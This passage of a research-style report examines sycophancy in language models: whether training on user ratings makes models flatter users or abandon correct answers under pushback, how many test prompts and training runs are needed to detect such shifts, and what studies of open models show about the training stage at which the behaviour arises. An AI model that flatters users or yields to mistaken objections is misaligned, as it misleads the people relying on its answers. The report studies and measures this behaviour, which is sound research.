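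Cursor's later announcements put less emphasis on hourly updates. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor highlights a method that gives the model written hints about particular mistakes within a long task. Robinson describes a slower process in which Cursor sorts thumbs ratings and comments into types of weakness, builds tests and training tasks around them, and uses A/B tests to see which checkpoint people prefer. A thumbs-down can therefore lead to a better test without being used as a reward.

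Composer 2.5 starts from the same open model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Cursor repeated the later training from that model, the new release lost the changes that live updates had made to Composer 2's weights. When a product restarts from its base model every few months, the effects of hourly updates can accumulate only between restarts, except for those that carry over through the training data.

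Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on November 30. The August announcement *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on curated data, examples generated by Grok 4.5, and simulated tasks, but doesn't mention live users. The sycophancy rate of 0.04 percent in xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 therefore can't be read as the result of an hourly loop.

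Cursor could produce such a result with little extra work. It already tests each Composer checkpoint before deployment, and could add a fixed set of prompts in which a programmer insists on a wrong diagnosis or asks for approval of a flawed design. At up to 33 checkpoints a week, a month of scores would provide more data points than Meta's entire series of character models.

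## When a shift can be detected and blamed on ratings

A month of sycophancy scores from a fast loop would be useful only if each score were precise enough to reveal a change and the company had a second series of models for comparison. Precision depends mostly on the number of test prompts, and adding more is cheap. A comparison series costs far more because it requires extra training runs.

### How many answers a test needs

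Two checkpoints that flatter equally often will still get slightly different scores, because every test uses a limited sample of answers. Suppose the old checkpoint flatters in a share *p*₁ of its answers and the new one in a share *p*₂. To tell them apart reliably, a company needs to test each on about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

prompts. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test detects a real change of this size four times in five.

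| Change | Sample needed for each version |
|---|---|
| Flattering answers rise from 10% to 15.5% | 570 prompts |
| Flattering answers rise from 10% to 12% | 3,800 prompts |
| Hearts rise by 9.7% from a rate of 0.1% | 1.7 million messages |

The first row represents one training round in the business-plan example, and the last represents the increase in hearts that Meta saw at a heart weight of 0.1. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

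The size of the test therefore affects how many cycles seem to pass before a model shifts. Suppose ratings favor flattery weakly, with a reward gap of 0.1β, and each cycle uses the latest model as its reference. Over five cycles, the share of flattering answers rises from 10 percent to 10.9, 11.9, 13.0, 14.2 and 15.5 percent. A company with 3,800 test prompts would probably notice the increase after two cycles, and one with 570 prompts after five, even though the models are identical.

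A company needs fewer prompts if it gives both checkpoints the same ones. If the two models' results on each prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed falls from 3,800 to about 1,900. Testing more checkpoints increases the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 54 percent with 15 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level. Dividing the significance level by 15 lowers that chance to about 5 percent but raises the number of prompts needed from 3,800 to about 7,000.

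Changes in rare reactions take much larger samples to detect. Han and colleagues gave each version of Meta's assistant a million prompts. If the true increase in hearts was 9.7 percent, a test of that size would detect it only about 56 percent of the time. They found a significant increase (*p* = 0.034), but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 18.7 percent. The evidence for the 28 percent increase at the higher weight is much stronger, since about 230,000 prompts per version would have been enough to detect it.

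These calculations treat every message as independent, although Han's team assigned users, not messages, to the versions. Someone who likes leaving hearts may leave several, so 20 messages from one person tell us less than one message each from 20 people. If each user contributes *m* messages and the correlation between a user's reactions is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

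With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. This raises the required sample from 1.7 to 3.4 million messages and the *p*-value for the 9.7 percent increase from 0.034 to about 0.13. The 28 percent increase would remain significant up to a factor of about 9.

Han and colleagues propose a release test that doesn't require waiting for rare user reactions, because their reward model scores every response. Across ten versions of the assistant, average scores on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. But even a more precise prediction of approval does not measure sycophancy.

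### What a sycophancy test has to measure

None of those ten versions was trained directly on hearts, yet they received different numbers of them. Hearts can increase because answers have improved, because more people are chatting casually, or because the model has become warmer without becoming less accurate. Hearts can also stay flat while sycophancy grows, as satisfaction scores did when Naveed and Fain told a model to flatter more. A change in ratings is therefore weak evidence about sycophancy in either direction.

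Behavior tests instead change what the user says they believe and keep everything else the same. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used four such tests on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

- **False claims.** The user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. This lowered accuracy by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop for Llama 2.
- **Pushback.** After the assistant answers, the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer on 32 percent of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86 percent.
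- **Feedback.** The user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and says they like or dislike it. The score is the difference in how often the comments are more positive than comments given without a stated opinion.
- **Repeated mistakes.** The user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. The researchers count how often the assistant repeats the error without mentioning the real poet.

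In the pushback test, changing an answer is right when the answer was wrong, so researchers usually count only the questions that the model first answered correctly. They also need to know how often the model changes its answer without any pressure. Huang and Cai had models defend an assigned verdict on a moral question, and included a neutral remark from the user as a control. An early checkpoint of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, abandoned its verdict 46 percent of the time after the neutral remark. Without that control, those changes would have looked like giving in to pressure from the user.

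A model can also hold an answer so firmly that a suggestion moves it without changing what it says. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates these effects for multiple-choice questions. A model's lead is

lead = log(probability of its own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer).

The push is the amount by which the user's suggestion reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose an older model has a lead of 1 and a push of 1.5, so it switches. A newer model with a lead of 4 and a push of 3 keeps its answer, even though the push is twice as large.

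In five families of open models, post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20. A company that counts only changed answers could therefore conclude that a model has become less sycophantic when it has only become more confident. To avoid this error, the researchers compare models on questions where their leads are equal. A larger lead also makes it harder for users to correct the model's mistakes.

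Test prompts can also become outdated. Huang and Cai tried to identify the fifth of their questions on which the released version of Tülu 3, another open model, gave way most. They did so with 90 percent precision using the model's previous checkpoint, but with only 50 percent using a different model trained from the same base. If a company restarts from a base model in each cycle, a test made up only of the last release's failures could miss many of the new model's failures. General tests also missed much of the targeted manipulation in the simulated-user experiments, so a company needs some prompts that resemble its riskiest conversations.

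### Sycophancy before preference training

Even a well-measured rise could come from another part of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released checkpoints from each main stage. In preference training, these models learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Two then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks whether an answer is correct.

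The researchers used three published tests. SycEval starts from 500 mathematics and 500 medical questions and challenges correct answers with four increasingly elaborate rebuttals. In an opinion test by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their beliefs and asks which of two positions is right. A model with no bias toward the user would agree with the user about half the time. ELEPHANT measures how often advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

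| Test and model | Pretrained base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
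| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Across all nine, the average change was only 0.3 points. The score after supervised fine-tuning was always at least 92 percent of the score after preference training, and Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences are probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

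That ratio makes some of the changes look smaller than they are, because a model that already agrees with users most of the time has little room to rise in percentage points. The 92 percent comes from Tülu 3 on the opinion test, where agreement rose from 84.8 to 92.0 percent. The odds of agreement slightly more than doubled, from 5.6 to 11.5, whereas one round in the business-plan example multiplies the odds by only 1.65.

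The large increases in ELEPHANT scores during supervised fine-tuning are also hard to interpret. A text predictor learns to write like an assistant at this stage, so some of the increase may be ordinary politeness, such as validating someone's feelings, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

The other studies agree that much, but not all, of the behavior exists early on. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 became much more likely to give way during mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and post-training when its developers added examples of instructions and answers. The extra chance of abandoning a verdict because the user disagreed rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps. This stage used no user ratings, yet the change was as large as any that later stages made to this model. Across the 29 models they followed from base to release, post-training as a whole moved this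 measure by a median of 11 points, up or down.

The multiple-choice study found that base models already give more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. It compared ten such preferences in base models and their released versions on four datasets, and the preference went in the same direction in both versions in 196 of 200 cases.

By contrast, giving in to a bare objection mostly appears after pretraining. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. It increased at each later stage in OLMo 2, but preference training reduced it in Tülu 3.

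### A large rise without any user ratings

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues also tested. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected to the answer in 11 ways. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference training. Yang and colleagues saw a rise of only 3.3 points at this stage on SycEval, where the model started from a much higher rate and faced more elaborate rebuttals.

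The preference data for OLMo 3 did not come from users. For about half of the pairs, the developers labeled the response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35 percent of the time. When they trained one with the labels swapped, it gave in 0.6 percent of the time. The prompts, responses and training method were the same in both runs, so the labels must have caused the difference.

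The data did not appear to favor flattery. Only 4 percent of the examples had more than one turn, and the preferred responses were no more likely than the others to agree with the user. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6 percent of the time. Preference training appears to have made the model resemble Qwen3-32B in general, including in how it reacts to objections. The same thing happened with six related training methods, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses had less than half the effect.

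If users choose a stronger model's answers because they are better, and that model also gives in to users more easily, training on those choices could pass on its sycophancy even though nobody rewarded it. A company couldn't rule this out by reading the rated examples. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples without reducing the behavior. But the model reached its full level of sycophancy only with at least 75,000 pairs.

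Blank and colleagues confirm that Tülu 3's sycophancy instead fell slightly at this stage, and the source of its preference data also helps explain why. Its developers had GPT-4-class judges pick the better response from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

These results weaken the argument Yang and colleagues make from data volume. They found similar levels of internal activity associated with sycophancy in the data for supervised fine-tuning and for preference training, and point out that the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning. But preference training uses the difference between two responses, so a modest number of pairs can have a large effect if that difference is consistent. In all three of their models, the preferred responses did show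 more of this activity than the rejected ones.

### When people's choices shape the reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured sycophancy while optimizing against the preference model behind Claude 2. The preference model's helpfulness data came from crowd-workers' choices, and its harmlessness data came from an AI system.

In one experiment, researchers generated up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. When there were more responses to choose from, the selected response was less likely to accept false claims or repeat the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes and to adapt its feedback to the user's opinion. In a separate 52-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning increased biased feedback and agreement with false claims but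 had no clear effect on repeated mistakes.

All these models were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which supports Yang and colleagues. Sharma's team adds that if the preference model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, training should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained. They also got less sycophantic answers from the same preference model by inserting a request for truthfulness before each conversation it scored. The scores therefore did favor sycophancy to some extent, but less consistently than we would expect if people simply rewarded flattery.

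Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar contradiction with Starling, a chatbot made by training the open model OpenChat-3.5 with reinforcement learning. Starling gave more positive feedback than usual on 70 percent of poems the user liked and on 7 percent of those the user disliked. This 63-point gap was only slightly larger than OpenChat's. The gap clearly shrank when they instead had OpenChat write several responses and kept the one that Starling's reward model scored highest.

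The comparison between Starling and OpenChat used 100 poems. By the earlier formula, that is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more in a rate near 50 percent, so the small increase may be chance. Starling's reward model was also trained only on AI-generated preferences. Sycophancy increased when responses were selected for the highest score from UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and AI preferences. This is consistent with human preferences adding a bias, but UltraRM was also larger, and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling's reward model may have been too small to learn to favor sycophancy.

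Shapira and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether the reward, the training method or their combination increases sycophancy. The Claude and Starling results show how a company could find that sycophancy falls when it tests its ratings by picking the best of several responses, then rises when it uses the same reward model in reinforcement learning.

### Whether the open models contradict the production cases

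Yang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy begins early is compatible with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. A model can acquire most of its sycophancy before any user rates it and still become noticeably more sycophantic when a company starts training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Early sycophancy may even make this easier, because reinforcement learning can only amplify responses that the model already gives.

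The open models also provide little evidence about live ratings. Their developers used fixed sets of preferences, and in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 a rule or a language model chose the better response. Nobody deployed the trained models, collected reactions and trained again, so these studies could not show a preference building up over several cycles. The models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

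Human preferences may have reached the fine-tuned models indirectly, because frontier models already trained on preferences wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. A company that fine-tunes on responses from its own earlier chatbots has the same problem, because ratings from past cycles may have shaped those responses.

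The studies undermine attempts to explain a rise in sycophancy by its timing alone. On the opinion test, the largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, and it came during OLMo 3's training with automatically checked answers. OpenAI's April 2025 update is similarly ambiguous because it combined several changes, and a side effect of the preference data, like the one in OLMo 3, could also have contributed to its sycophancy.

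### A comparison that would isolate ratings

To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the two series of models described earlier, one trained with ratings and one without. They would start both from the same checkpoint, train them on the same schedule and run the same tests of sycophancy and accuracy after every cycle. A third series with more weight on ratings would help further, because an effect of ratings should usually grow with the weight.

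Han and colleagues' single round at Meta is the nearest published example, but the heart reward had its own set of prompts, so a higher weight may have meant more training on everyday conversations in general. Shuffling the ratings would be a better control than removing them. Each response in the control series would receive a rating from another response in the same type of conversation. Both series would then have the same prompts, number of steps and share of positive ratings, but the shuffled ratings would contain no information about which responses users liked.

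Each series also needs its own users, who stay with it for the whole experiment. Otherwise, conversations with the rating-trained models would enter the control series' training data and could spread the same habits, as "OMG" spread between versions of Meta's characters. For the same reason, the company would have to choose the control series' releases without looking at ratings or usage.

One run in each series isn't enough, because training the same model twice with different random seeds gives different results. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, sycophancy grew in only five of ten repeats of one setup. More test prompts cannot solve this problem. If *s* is the standard deviation between repeated runs and *d* is the effect to be detected, each series needs roughly

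*R* = 2 × 7.85 × *s*²/*d*²

runs, where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. Suppose repeated runs differ by 2 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15.5 percent then takes about three runs per series, or a few more because *s* itself has to be estimated. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent takes 16. A gradual drift would therefore be expensive to blame on ratings in its first cycle, and much cheaper after several, when the difference has grown.

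The company could learn more by switching some of the rating-trained models to shuffled ratings halfway through. If their sycophancy fell back, the effect would depend on continued training on real user ratings. If it stayed the same, the shift would persist in the weights or the accumulated data, and turning off the reward would not undo it.

A large company could supply the computing power. A round of Meta's training took one to two days on 256 processors. Two series, each with three runs of six cycles, add up to 36 rounds, or 36 to 72 days on the same hardware. Collecting the ratings is harder. If each run needs its own 100,000 hearts per cycle, and users leave one on 0.1 percent of messages, each run needs 100 million messages per cycle. The three rating-trained runs and the three control runs, which use shuffled ratings, need 600 million in total. A service the size of ChatGPT handles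 that many in about six hours, while a service with a million messages a day would need more than a year and a half for each cycle.
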